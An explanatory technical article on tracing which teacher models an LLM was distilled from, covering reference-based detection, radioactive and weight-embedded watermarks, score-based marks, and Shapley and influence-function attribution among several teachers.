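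For R1, the method ranked o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top, and the character gap was 0.937. According to the researchers, R1 may have been "influenced by or distilled from" one of those models. They used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model, as the reference, although R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The comparison therefore includes the effects of V3-Base's pretraining, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that some web pages in that pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Even a correct result could reflect this indirect exposure.

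R1's character gap is about 13 times the largest gap among the known students of o1. Heavier training on o1's text might explain this, but so might comparing R1 with a distant reference, because a newer model may handle unusual characters better. The Llama and Gemma comparisons don't rule this out, since each used a close predecessor as its reference. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, employs one of the paper's authors and helped fund the research.

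The third case, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, had no suitable reference. The researchers used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, mainly to illustrate the problem. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. The character gap was 0.51 for the 20B model and 0.83 for the 120B model. With the 20B model as the reference, the gap for the 120B model was still 0.32.

The researchers say this raises the possibility of influence from the same group of models, o1, R1 and QwQ, but call the conclusion "highly uncertain". It is especially unclear which model influenced which, because R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1, and OpenAI could have trained gpt-oss on o1's text directly. The low score of o1 doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning.

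### An independent test

Jang and colleagues tested DistillDetect on the same twelve descendants of R1 that they used for SCOUT. The table shows how many of the twelve the method matched to R1 with each reference, on the same mathematics prompts (OpenMathInstruct and s1) and conversation prompts (OASST1 and Dolly):

| Reference checkpoint | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
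| Qwen base, before training on R1's text | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Distilled parent, after training on R1's text | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Adding up the changes explains why the second reference fails. Let S⁰ be the Qwen base, S¹ the distilled parent and S² the released descendant. The full change is the sum of two steps:

ℓ(S⁰) − ℓ(S²) = [ℓ(S⁰) − ℓ(S¹)] + [ℓ(S¹) − ℓ(S²)]

The first bracket contains the effect of training on R1's text. With S¹ as the reference, only the second bracket remains. Suppose ℓ for R1's answers falls from 1.40 at S⁰ to 1.00 at S¹ and then to 0.98 after later training, while ℓ for another candidate's answers falls from 1.20 to 1.10 and then to 1.05. Measured from S⁰, the drop is 0.42 for R1 and 0.15 for the other candidate. Measured from S¹, the drops are 0.02 and 0.05, so later training alone puts the other candidate first, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that R1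 was never the teacher.

This is a practical risk because a descendant's listed parent is often the distilled model. Two of the twelve descendants had trained on R1's answers again after S¹, so for them even the later step could correctly point to R1.

The reference was the right one, so the conversation results need another explanation. Random variation doesn't explain them. With five Dolly prompts, the method matched all twelve models to R1 in about 14% of random draws, but with 100 prompts it never did. On OASST1, R1 had the highest score on 36% of individual prompts, compared with the 10% expected by chance, but some other candidate always had a higher average.

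The most likely cause is that ordinary training raised the probability of some candidates' answers more than others'. The Qwen bases were mathematics models without training as assistants, and DeepSeek's training text was mostly mathematics and programming. Learning to answer at all could have made ordinary assistant prose much more probable, and the candidate whose prose was least familiar to the base might gain most, whoever the teacher was. This explanation fits the earlier failures with base models as references and the better result for students that had trained on conversation, where the method detected 13 of 19 teachers, but no experiment has tested it directly. SCOUT matched all twelve models to R1 on the same prompts, so the models' answers did contain evidence of the teacher.

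A suitable reference still helps, especially when the pool contains close relatives of the teacher. When Jang and colleagues added six other models trained on R1's text to the pool, SCOUT matched only one of seven students to R1, but DistillDetect matched six. Another model's text may be easy for a student to predict because the two share a base, but it would also have been easy for the base to predict, so subtracting the base's value removes that effect. Whether the reference reduces the amount of text needed depends on the prompts. With five OpenMathInstruct prompts, DistillDetect's average scores matched all twelve descendants to R1 in 96% of random draws, against 40% for SCOUT's. With 20 s1 prompts, SCOUT did better, at 98% against 76%.

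Using an early checkpoint as the reference doesn't solve the problem of a second teacher. When students of one teacher then trained on another's answers, DistillDetect eventually selected the second teacher for 14 of 18 students, even though its reference was the original base. An investigator with every checkpoint could score each step separately and look for the first teacher in the first step, but public releases seldom include them all.

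### Using the student's weights to design test inputs

Without an earlier checkpoint, the student's current weights may still help an investigator choose informative inputs. Shi, Zheng and colleagues did this for image models in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025). They assume that the student's weights are public, that outsiders can query each candidate teacher through an interface, and that nobody has the training data.

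For image classifiers, Shi and colleagues train a generator to produce artificial images that the student classifies with confidence. The images must also produce the same averages and variances in the student's internal layers as those layers recorded during training, which keeps the images close to the original data. The investigator runs the images through the student and every candidate teacher, then selects the candidate whose class probabilities most closely match the student's. One version compares the probabilities image by image, and another compares the pattern across all the images. The researchers expect such images to separate the candidates well because a student may have copied its teacher's overconfidence on particular inputs.

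For text-to-image models, the method compares the images they generate from an empty prompt. It improved accuracy over the best earlier methods by 59.6% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, and by 20.0% for text-to-image models. Each student had learned from one of the candidates, so these figures measure how well the method picks the teacher from a group that includes it. With a threshold, the same score can be used to test whether a single suspected model was the teacher.

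The approach would need changes for language models. They usually don't store the averages and variances that guide the image generator, and commercial services may return text without the probabilities that the classifier comparison uses. The student's weights also reflect all its training, so test inputs designed from them might reveal that two models share a source, not that one taught the other.

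### Training comparison students

An investigator can also create the missing comparison by training new students, some on the suspected teacher's answers and others without them, and then checking which group the suspect model resembles. Researchers call these students shadow models. *Distillation Lineage Inspector* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test one suspected teacher at a time. Jang and colleagues note that even the version that needs only text requires training both the shadow models and the auditing model that produces the verdict.

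*Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) reports a small test of the idea. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every suspect and comparison student started from Llama-3.2-3B. The distilled suspects were trained on the teacher's written reasoning, and the independent ones were trained on reference answers. A single example barely separated the two groups, but combining evidence from many examples correctly separated all 50 distilled suspects from the 50 independent ones.

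The test made no errors on 50 independent suspects, but its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%. More importantly, the suspects and the comparison students had the same base and training procedure, which an investigator could rarely arrange with a real suspect. The independent students also had not trained on another model's reasoning, so the test may partly detect training on written reasoning in general. Adding comparison students of a second teacher would show whether the test can tell one teacher from another.

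The signal weakened when the suspect models trained on the teacher's paraphrases of its own reasoning, and weakened further when a Mistral model wrote the paraphrases. This bears on whether DistillDetect would identify the original teacher or the model that rewrote its text, a question Rawat and colleagues leave open. Both models shaped the training data in such a case, so a result that can identify only one teacher would omit the other.

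## Can a developer mark its model's outputs so that students can be recognised?

The signatures that SCOUT detects are unintended, so investigators need known students to judge how strong a signature must be to count as evidence. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by deliberately adding a signature such as a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that readers don't notice but anyone with a secret key can measure. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will write watermarked text, and several other major providers are making the same change to comply with the EU's AI Act.

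Companies add these watermarks to identify text that a model wrote. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that the watermarks also leave a trace in models trained on the text. They called such watermarks radioactive, a term earlier researchers had used for altered images that leave a trace in a model trained on them.

### How a green list works

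In a common design, before the teacher picks each new token, a program uses the last few tokens and the secret key to determine which part of the vocabulary, often a quarter or a half, is "green" at that position. The program then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token before the scores become probabilities. The green list changes from one position to the next because the preceding tokens change.

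Suppose a teacher is equally likely to continue with "big" or "large", and only "large" is green. With δ = 3, the value Sander and colleagues used, the odds of "large" rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability goes from 50% to 95%. After other tokens, "big" may be the green word, so the text as a whole favours neither. Someone with the key can rebuild the list at every position and count the green tokens.

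If "large" follows a certain pair of tokens 95% of the time in a student's training text, the student learns to give "large" a probability of about 95% after that pair. It learns this without any labels on the green tokens, and even if its developers don't know that a watermark exists.

The student learns these preferences one context at a time, because the green list for one pair of tokens is no guide to the list for another. It therefore picks up the mark more strongly when the same contexts recur often. In one comparison by Sander and colleagues, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when each list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four.

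### Counting green tokens

If the student's weights are public, the investigator can run marked text from the teacher through the student and record the student's most likely next token at each position. This recreates the contexts in which the student may have learned green tokens. If the student is available only through a service, the investigator has to prompt it and score its answers.

Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each position and the investigator scores 10,000 distinct tokens. A model that never met the mark should produce about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. If the student produces 5,200, then

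z = (5,200 − 5,000) / 50 = 4

and the p-value is about 0.00003. An excess of two percentage points would be invisible in a single answer, but over 10,000 tokens it would arise by luck only about three times in 100,000. The secret key determines the green lists at random, so this calculation needs no collection of known students.

The calculation is valid only if each combination of a token and its preceding tokens occurs once. A token that follows the same preceding tokens always has the same colour, so repeating a phrase adds no evidence. If the 10,000 tokens consisted of 100 combinations that each occurred 100 times, they would amount to 100 coin tosses, each counted 100 times. The standard deviation would be 500 instead of 50, and 5,200 green tokens would give z = 0.4, which is no evidence.

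A second problem is that the investigator's prompts contain marked text, and a model often repeats phrases from its prompt, including their green tokens, whether or not it trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues therefore score each combination once and skip any whose preceding tokens have already appeared in the marked text in the model's context. *TextSeal* (2026) gives the same two reasons for removing repeats.

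Sander and colleagues tested the rules on models that had not trained on marked text. The p-values for these models should average 0.5. With both rules, they averaged 0.46 for models with public weights and 0.42 for models that the investigator could only prompt. When the researchers kept the first rule (scoring each combination once) but dropped the second (guarding against copying), the averages fell to 0.05 and less than 10⁻³⁰, respectively. An investigator who left out the second rule could therefore wrongly accuse a developer on what looked like near-certain evidence.

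For the main experiment, Llama-2-chat-7B wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the older Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. The results depended on what the investigator could use:

| Access to the student | Marked text available to the investigator | Share of marked training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The student's own training text | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
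| Answers only | The student's own training text | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | Other text by the same teacher | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | Other text by the same teacher | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The last two rows matter most in practice, because a teacher's developer rarely knows which answers a student learned from. The investigator still needs to guess what kind of text the student trained on. After one student had trained on marked English text, English prompts gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, but prompts in the least favourable other language gave about 0.008.

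### Choosing tokens by their effect on a student

A green list raises the score of every green token equally, including tokens that make no sense in context. A strong mark can therefore make the model write a wrong digit in a calculation. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead choose tokens by how much they should strengthen the mark in a student trained on them.

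The developer doesn't know which model the student will be, so a small proxy model stands in for it. Write q(t) for the proxy's probability of token t, and L for the total probability it gives to green tokens. Xu and colleagues estimate how much one training step on t would increase L. To make the estimate cheap to compute, they assume that training can shift the scores of all tokens equally easily, which they prove only for a model whose final layer alone is trainable. The teacher then adds λΔ(t) to each token's score, where λ sets the strength of the mark and

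Δ(t) = q(t)(1 − L) if t is green, and −q(t)L if it is not.

Because q(t) multiplies both expressions, the method barely changes tokens that the proxy considers implausible. This invented example has only two possible tokens, one of them green. It assumes that the teacher and proxy agree and ignores the sampling temperature. The strengths, δ = 6 and λ = 140, come from one of the experiments:

| Green token's original probability | With a plain green list | With antidistillation fingerprinting |
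|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 80% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 0.13% |

Both methods nearly always pick the green token when either token would be suitable. When the green token is almost certainly wrong, the plain green-list method still picks it 29% of the time.

Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a student of R1, as the teacher. It wrote solutions to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and they fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on the solutions. At equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 with their method and 0.09 with a plain green list. They calculated these p-values with a conservative formula, exp[−2n(g − γ)²], where n is the number of contexts, g is the observed green share and γ is the expected share. For the 5,200 green tokens in the earlier example, the formula gives 0.0003, about ten times the usual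 p-value.

Xu and colleagues also trained 100 marked and 100 unmarked students for each method. In the hardest test, the student came from a different family than the proxy, and the investigator saw only the student's answers. At a threshold that flagged no unmarked students, their method detected 55% of the marked students, while the plain green list detected 24%. These figures are slightly favourable to both methods, because the researchers set the threshold with the same students they used to measure detection. Even with no false positives among 100 unmarked students, the true false-positive rate could be almost 3%.

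The mark also made the teacher less accurate. The teacher solved 67% of the problems in this test, compared with about 80% with a weaker mark and about 40% with the strongest mark that the researchers illustrate. Xu and colleagues expect developers to mark only answers to requests that look like attempts to copy the model. A student might then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and in their tests, detection became harder as the share of marked answers fell.

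Commercial watermarks have to distort text much less, since they apply to ordinary customers. Anthropic says its method has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers. *Radioactive Feedback*, a paper from October 2026, describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which has a different design from the green lists above. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students need many more examples to learn watermarks that distort the text less. Recognising a student of Claude this way might therefore take a lot of training text, but the green-list experiments can't show how much.

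### Marks stored in the teacher's weights

The program that picks the tokens usually applies the green list, so anyone who copies the weights and runs them with another program gets unmarked text. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) put the mark into the weights of mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends every token to only a few of them.

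The developer uses a secret key to choose three experts and a fixed green list of a quarter of the vocabulary, then trains those experts to favour the green tokens. The mark acts only at positions where the router sends the token to at least one marked expert, which in two of the models was a little over a third of the tokens.

To test a text, the developer runs it through the marked model to find the positions where these experts would be active, and counts the green tokens that follow. It uses the unmarked version of the model to work out how many to expect. Suppose a text has 100 such positions and the unmarked model would produce 25 green tokens there, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the text has 40 green tokens, its score is about 3.5, because 40 is about 3.5 standard deviations above 25. The developer flags a text if its score exceeds a threshold set with four kinds of innocent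 text, so that no more than about 1% of each kind would be flagged.

te Lintelo and colleagues then had each of two marked models write 40,000 passages and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. The control students learned from the unmarked version of the same teacher, using the same prompts:

| Teacher | Teacher's own texts flagged | Texts by its student flagged | Texts by the control student flagged |
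|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 95.3% | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 91.6% | 81.1% | 1.3% |

Only the mark differed between the two groups of students, so this is strong evidence that they inherited it from the text. The Llama students have no experts or router, so they must have learned to favour green tokens in the contexts that activate the teacher's marked experts. These percentages are for single texts, and combining many texts would give clearer evidence.

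The control students slightly exceeded the 1% target, so the researchers recommend including such students when setting the threshold. Marking made the teachers moderately worse. Their average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, and the perplexity of their text, which measures how poorly another model predicts it, rose by 16.0% and 12.8%.

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PROSE, a method that marks the structure of sentences instead of individual words. The developer writes private templates for the concluding sentences of answers in one subject. A mathematics template might present the result as the outcome of a calculation, as in "Adding the two amounts gives 72" instead of "The answer is 72". Another model writes answers that follow the templates, and a parser checks that they do. The developer then fine-tunes its own model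 on these answers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

A marked Qwen2.5-3B used the templates in 98 of 100 new GSM8K answers. On each of five unrelated datasets, it used them in none of 100. To decide whether a suspect model carries the mark, Sun and colleagues ask it 100 mathematics questions and count the matches. They assume that an unmarked model matches at most 2.95% of the time, and they accept a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. The threshold is then

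100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5

which they round up to 22.

They trained students on 1,000 of the marked model's answers and varied the share that came from mathematics questions. With 5%, or 50 answers, the student matched a template 57 times out of 100, and with larger shares the count levelled off at around 90. They also tested five other marks, including a green list limited to mathematics, and could not detect any of them in any of the students. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned each of their students on about 100 times as many examples, so the small training set may explain why the green list failed here.

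The test did not detect the student that saw no mathematics answers, although all 1,000 of its training examples included the marked model's answers to ordinary questions. The test also has a weaker statistical basis than a green list, because people and unmarked models could write similar conclusions. The natural control would be a student trained on mathematics answers from an unmarked copy of the teacher, as in te Lintelo and colleagues' experiment.

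### Marks that pass through scores

A teacher can leave a mark even when it writes none of the training text. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students by reinforcement learning on scores from another model, which also followed a hidden rule. It raised a solution's score by 5% of the scale if the solution was good enough and showed a chosen feature, such as a style of quotation marks or a particular way of solving a geometry problem. It lowered the score by the same amount if the solution showed the alternative feature. On a 100-point scale, two solutions that both deserved 80 would get 85 and 75 if one showed the chosen feature and the other showed the alternative.

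The students gradually came to favour the chosen features. In tests with a single feature, the share of correct solutions with that feature was 6.0 to 64.9 percentage points higher than in students trained on honest scores. Li and colleagues flagged all eight marked students in their main detection test and none of 40 unmarked models from other families. They ranked each suspect against a fixed pool of unmarked models, a method that needs at least 100 such models to give a p-value below 1%.

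### What a detected mark proves

A positive green-list test shows that marked text entered the student's training at some stage. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) states the null hypothesis that the suspect model "has never been in contact with the watermark". If the mark passes through scores, a positive test shows that the student trained on marked scores.

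The random key makes the test similar to a randomised experiment, because with a different key the teacher would have written different tokens and the student would favour those instead. The marked text therefore changed the student's behaviour, but it may only have made the student prefer "large" to "big" in certain contexts.

Finding the mark in a student's outputs doesn't show that its other traits came from the marked text. If 5% of the student's training data carried the mark, everything a user would notice could have come from the other 95%. A student can also inherit traits without the mark. Te Lintelo and colleagues trained their control students on unmarked outputs from the same models, so those students could have inherited other habits without the test detecting a mark in their texts. To trace a refusal or a false belief to marked text, an investigator would still need a control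 student trained without that text.

The mark also doesn't show that the student's developers took the text directly from the teacher. They may have used a public dataset or crawled web pages that contained marked answers. DeepSeek crawled pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, though those answers may not have been marked. Sander and colleagues mention that people paid to write training examples may use a chatbot instead. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that someone could train a model to imitate another company's watermark and use that model to damage the company's reputation.

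The text may also come from an earlier student that learned the mark. *BitMark* (2025), which describes a watermark for image generators, presents this as an advantage because owners can trace even data that came from their model indirectly. But it also makes it harder to tell which model taught which.

Both students and fine-tuned copies of the teacher carry marks that were placed in its weights. A positive test for PROSE or the mixture-of-experts mark therefore doesn't show whether the suspect descends from the teacher through weights or through data. If the suspect's weights are public, the permutation test or a similar comparison could help to tell which.

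A negative result proves much less than a positive one. Xu and colleagues missed 45% of the students in their hardest test, and PROSE missed a student that had learned from the teacher's answers on other subjects. Huang, Tong and Chen also point out in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) that a developer must add the mark before releasing the model, so a watermark can't reveal students of a model that never had one.

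### Later training and a second generation

Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student on data that was 10% marked, then on human-written conversations. The second round raised the typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the mark became much weaker but remained far above chance. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* reports that students trained to write watermarked text lose this ability after fine-tuning on normal text. The two findings may be compatible, because Sander and colleagues looked for faint preferences across thousands of predictions, and these preferences can remain when a student's own writing no longer carries an obvious mark.

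Li and colleagues report that marks learned from scores also remained detectable after continued training. For the two marks stored in weights, researchers tested the effect of later training on the marked model itself, not on its students. After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, te Lintelo and colleagues still flagged 60.4% of OLMoE's texts and 65.5% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's. Sun and colleagues still detected PROSE after fine-tuning on each of four datasets. A student might lose its mark faster because it starts with a weaker one.

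All these experiments stop at the first student, so they don't directly show whether a second student would inherit the mark from the first. A weak mark could fade quickly. Suppose 60% of a teacher's tokens are green instead of the expected 50%, and 52% of its student's are, so the student has kept a fifth of the excess. If a second student keeps a fifth of what remains, 50.4% of its tokens will be green, and an investigator will need 250,000 distinct tokens to reach z = 4, compared with 10,000 for the first student.

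Stronger marks could last for more generations. Te Lintelo and colleagues could flag about 80% of their students' texts one at a time, so a model trained on those texts would learn from a mark nearly as strong as the one the first student learned from. For images, *BitMark* reports detecting 99.7% of the pictures made by a second model trained on marked pictures, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Training a third model on the second model's pictures would directly test whether the mark is inherited over two generations.

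## How can an inherited behaviour be divided among several teachers?

A watermark can show that a student trained on a teacher's text, but not how much of a particular behaviour came from that text. This is harder to work out when there are several teachers. Dream-7B carries signatures of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the strength of a signature doesn't measure how much that teacher contributed. Liu and colleagues could compare LIMO-v2's sentences with only one of its teachers at a time.

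Researchers in training-data attribution estimate how much individual training examples changed a model's behaviour. A developer who knows which teacher wrote each example can apply the same methods to each teacher's examples as a group. Outsiders rarely have that information, so these methods mainly suit developers and auditors who can see the training data.

### What to divide

An investigator first needs a number that measures the behaviour, such as the percentage of answers in which a student names a certain animal. The value v(S) is that number for a student trained on text from the set of teachers S. *Local Shapley* (2026) specifies that the training procedure stays the same in such comparisons, so only the data differ. The investigator then divides the total gain, v(all teachers) − v(no teacher), among the teachers.

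Suppose three teachers, A, B and C, give these results:

| Teachers | Answers showing the trait |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| A | 30% |
| B | 10% |
| C | 4% |
| A and B | 50% |
| A and C | 28% |
| B and C | 10% |
| A, B and C | 46% |

The meaning of the total gain of 42 percentage points depends on what replaces a missing teacher's text. If nothing replaces it, the student trains on fewer examples, which could change its behaviour regardless of who wrote them. The investigator can keep the number of training steps constant by repeating the remaining text, or fill the gap with a neutral model's answers to the same prompts. With neutral answers, the "no teacher" student trains for as long as the others, so the gain excludes the general effects of training.

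### Leaving out one teacher at a time

Leave-one-out retraining measures how much of the behaviour disappears without one teacher's text:

effect of i = v(all teachers) − v(all teachers except i)

Removing A's text lowers the trait by 46 − 10 = 36 points, and removing B's lowers it by 46 − 28 = 18 points. Removing C's text raises it by 4 points, from 46 to 50. With n teachers, the method needs only n students besides the original.

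However, the three effects add up to 50 points, and the total gain was only 42. The method can also give a total that is much too small. Suppose two teachers wrote nearly the same text, and either one alone raises the trait from 4% to 30%, but using both raises it no further. Removing either teacher changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero, even though together they raised the trait by 26 points.

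### Shapley values

*Data Shapley* (2019) criticises leave-one-out for failing to divide credit fairly and proposes a method from game theory instead. A source of data can be one example or a whole set, so a source can be a teacher. The investigator adds the teachers one at a time, records how much each changes the behaviour, and averages the changes over every possible order:

| Order | A's change | B's change | C's change | Total |
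|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 26 | 20 | −4 | 42 |
| A, C, B | 26 | 18 | −2 | 42 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 6 | −4 | 42 |
| B, C, A | 36 | 6 | 0 | 42 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 18 | 0 | 42 |
| C, B, A | 36 | 6 | 0 | 42 |
| **Average** | **31.3** | **12.3** | **−1.7** | **42** |

The order here is only a device for calculation. Each student trains on a shuffled mixture of its teachers' text. Grouping the orders by which teachers come before i gives the usual formula,

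φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of teachers that excludes i, and |S| is the number of teachers in the set.

The two methods differ in how they treat interactions between teachers. On their own, A adds 26 points, B adds 6 and C adds none, for a total of 32. A and B together add 46, so 14 points appear only when the student has both teachers. C takes away 2 points when combined with A, and another 2 when B is also present. The total gain from all three is therefore 32 + 14 − 2 − 2 = 42.

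Removing either A or B loses all 14 points that come from their interaction. Leave-one-out therefore counts every two-teacher interaction twice and the three-teacher interaction three times: 32 + 28 − 4 − 6 = 50. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the teachers involved, so it counts every point once.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists four rules that only the Shapley value satisfies. A source that never changes anything gets zero, and sources with the same effect in every combination get the same score. Scores for two behaviours can be added, and the scores of all the sources sum to the total. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) calls the last rule the most controversial, because many uses of such scores need only a ranking. However, an investigator who wants to divide a behaviour among sources needs the scores to sum to the total.

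A Shapley share doesn't predict the effect of removing a teacher. Teacher A's share is 31.3 points, but in the table A adds 24, 26, 36 or 40 points, depending on which teachers are already present. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives the same warning and adds that two sources with equal scores may not be interchangeable.

The shares also depend on the scale used to measure the effects. In percentage points, A and B reinforce each other. But A alone multiplies the rate by 7.5 and B alone by 2.5. If these effects multiplied, A and B together would produce a rate of 75%, rather than the actual 50%. On a logarithmic scale, their effects therefore partly overlap. An investigator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

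The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Three teachers require eight values of v, ten require 1,024, and twenty require more than a million. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which divides credit among languages in a training set, gives the number of models as 2ᴷ − 1 for K languages. To reduce the computation, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averages over 64 random orders, reuses the result when a combination recurs, and retrains a small proxy model. With ten teachers, 64 orders would involve at most 432 different combinations.

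DeepSeek trained its 7B student on text from two teachers, an early R1 checkpoint and the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline. It could calculate each teacher's exact share of a behaviour by training just two more students, one on each teacher's text. The other two values it needs are the behaviour of the original Qwen model, which was trained on neither teacher's text, and of the released student, which was trained on both. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) divides credit in a similar way among sets of human or machine preferences, based on the behaviour of the model trained on them.

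### Estimates that need less retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining at all. In the notation of Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, the estimated change in a behaviour f after removing example z is

I(z) = (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

where N is the number of training examples and θ is the trained model's weights. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the weights would move to fit z less well, and ∇f shows how the behaviour responds to small changes in the weights. H is the average curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would move. If f measures the trait, a negative I(z) means that the example supported it, because the trait would be weaker without it.

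The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, that H is invertible, and that removing the data changes the weights only slightly. Language model training rarely reaches an exact minimum. The measure of behaviour must also change smoothly with the weights, so researchers usually use the log-probability of a particular answer instead of a percentage of answers. For a model with seven billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so they use approximations such as EK-FAC, which treats H as a product of much smaller tables.

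Three other methods make different compromises:

- **TracIn** avoids H. It takes several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies the gradient of the example by the gradient of the behaviour at each one, and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate.
- **TRAK** uses random projection to shrink each gradient to a few thousand numbers, φ. The score is φ(f)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z)q(z), where Φ is the table of shrunken gradients for all training examples and q(z) is larger for examples the model predicts poorly. It treats the model as approximately linear in its weights, and researchers usually average the scores over several trained models.
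- **Datamodels** require training many models on random subsets of the data. A regression then predicts the behaviour from which examples each subset contained: v(S) ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢ, with the sum over the examples in S. The method needs no gradients but may need thousands of models when every example has its own coefficient.

A datamodel takes much less compute to fit with one coefficient per teacher. Fitted to the eight students in the table, it gives A 31.5 points, B 12.5 and C −1.5. These sum to 42.5 because the regression weights every combination equally, while the Shapley value weights every order equally. The equation has no term for interactions, so it predicts 45.5% for A and B together instead of 50%.

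### Adding up example scores by teacher

To score a teacher, an investigator can add up the influence scores of all its examples. This is simple and takes little compute, but it is accurate only if the examples' effects don't interact and removing them all is still a small change. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) shows that the average effect of deleting a group equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual.

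A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the model is a single number, which training sets to the average of its examples. Half of the examples come from teacher A and have the value 1, and the other half have the value 0. The trained model is 0.5, and without A it would be 0, so A's true effect is 0.5. Adding up the influence scores of A's examples gives an estimate of only 0.25. Each score measures the effect of removing one example while the rest of A's examples remain and keep the average up, but removing all of them takes away that support too. In this model, the estimate is always the true effect multiplied by (1 − A's share of the data), so for a teacher that supplied 1% of the examples, it would be 99% of the true effect.

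Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same kind of underestimate in real data. They removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the examples from five datasets and retrained a simple classifier each time. The summed scores were often too small, but ranking the groups by score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by measured effect (rank correlation 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order).

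They also tested groups that resemble teachers more closely, such as the sentences each crowdworker had written for a language-task dataset. The rank correlation between these groups' predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict that worker's influence, so a teacher's share of the training text may also be a poor guide to its share of a behaviour.

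These results apply to logistic regression. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples in which the summed score had the wrong sign. Heo and colleagues later tested groups of very similar examples in six combinations of datasets and models, including small neural networks. The rank correlation for summed influence scores ranged from strong to almost zero, and summing TRAK or TracIn scores worked about as well as summing influence scores.

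Heo and colleagues add a correction for interactions. Write u for the estimated change in the weights from one example, H⁻¹∇ℓ, and U for the sum of these changes over a group. The corrected estimate is

(1/N) ∇fᵀU + (1/2N²) Uᵀ H_f U

where H_f is the curvature of the behaviour. If the group combines the examples of teachers A and B, expanding the second part produces a separate term for their interaction, (1/N²) U_Aᵀ H_f U_B. The correction raised the correlation with retraining in all six tests, by up to 0.67.

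This method doesn't correct errors in the estimated change in the weights, which is where the error in the averaging example comes from. The behaviour in that example has no curvature, so the correction is zero and the estimate remains 0.25.

In a larger experiment, Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples from about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the best individual influence scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tests, compared with 63.0 for choosing at random. Accounting for interactions between examples raised the average to 66.9. The best individual examples probably duplicated one another. The experiment shows that adding up good individual scores can give a poor estimate for a group, although it measured the quality of selected data rather than a source's share of a behaviour.

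### Teachers that gave similar text or learned from each other

If two teachers supply nearly the same text, the Shapley value splits their joint contribution equally. In the earlier example of two interchangeable teachers, each gets 13 of the 26 points. If a third teacher supplies the same text, each share falls to 8.7. The first teacher's share shrinks only because the developer had other sources for the same text, not because its own text changed. Scoring the three as a group would give a more stable answer of 26 points.

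Similar text from different teachers may have a common origin. Suppose A has a trait, B acquired it by training on A's text, and the student trains on text from both. Removing A's text from the student's data might change nothing, because the student can still learn the trait from B's text. If the investigator also retrained B without A's text, the trait might disappear from the student. A's direct effect would then be zero, and its total effect would be the full 26 points. An audit of the student's training data can estimate only the direct effect.

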